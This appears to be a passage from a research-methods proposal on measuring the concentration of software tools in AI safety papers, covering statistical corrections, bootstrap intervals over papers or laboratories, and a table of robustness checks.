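The project should publish the raw and corrected share for each main tool, with intervals, and name the correction it used. It should also publish paper-level recall and specificity for each period, subfield and kind of tool, the difference in recall + specificity − 1 between any groups it compares, the agreement between readers, and the labels themselves. To calculate the intervals, it can redraw the papers at random thousands of times and repeat the whole calculation each time. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a study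 of peer review, drawing whole papers instead of individual comments because comments on the same paper are related. For tools, drawing whole laboratories would be safer, because papers from the same laboratory often share code.

These intervals cover sampling and extraction errors, but not the choice of what to count. The project should therefore repeat the analysis with other reasonable choices, ideally listed before anyone has seen the trend:

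| Choice | Versions to compare |
|---|---|
| Entity level | Exact version or checkpoint; library or model family; general method |
| Forks | Counted with the original; counted separately |
| Definition of AI safety | Narrow; broad |
| Neighbouring literature | With and without papers on jailbreaks |
| Mix of subfields | As it was each year; held constant |
| Type of document | Papers only; papers and forum posts |
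| Laboratories | All; leaving out the largest contributor |

If the concentration index for libraries rises in nearly all of these versions, the choice of definitions probably did not create the trend. If it rises only when the jailbreak papers are included, the project should report the rise as a change in the mix of papers. If the rise disappears when the largest laboratory's papers are excluded, that would mean that one group has standardised its own code.
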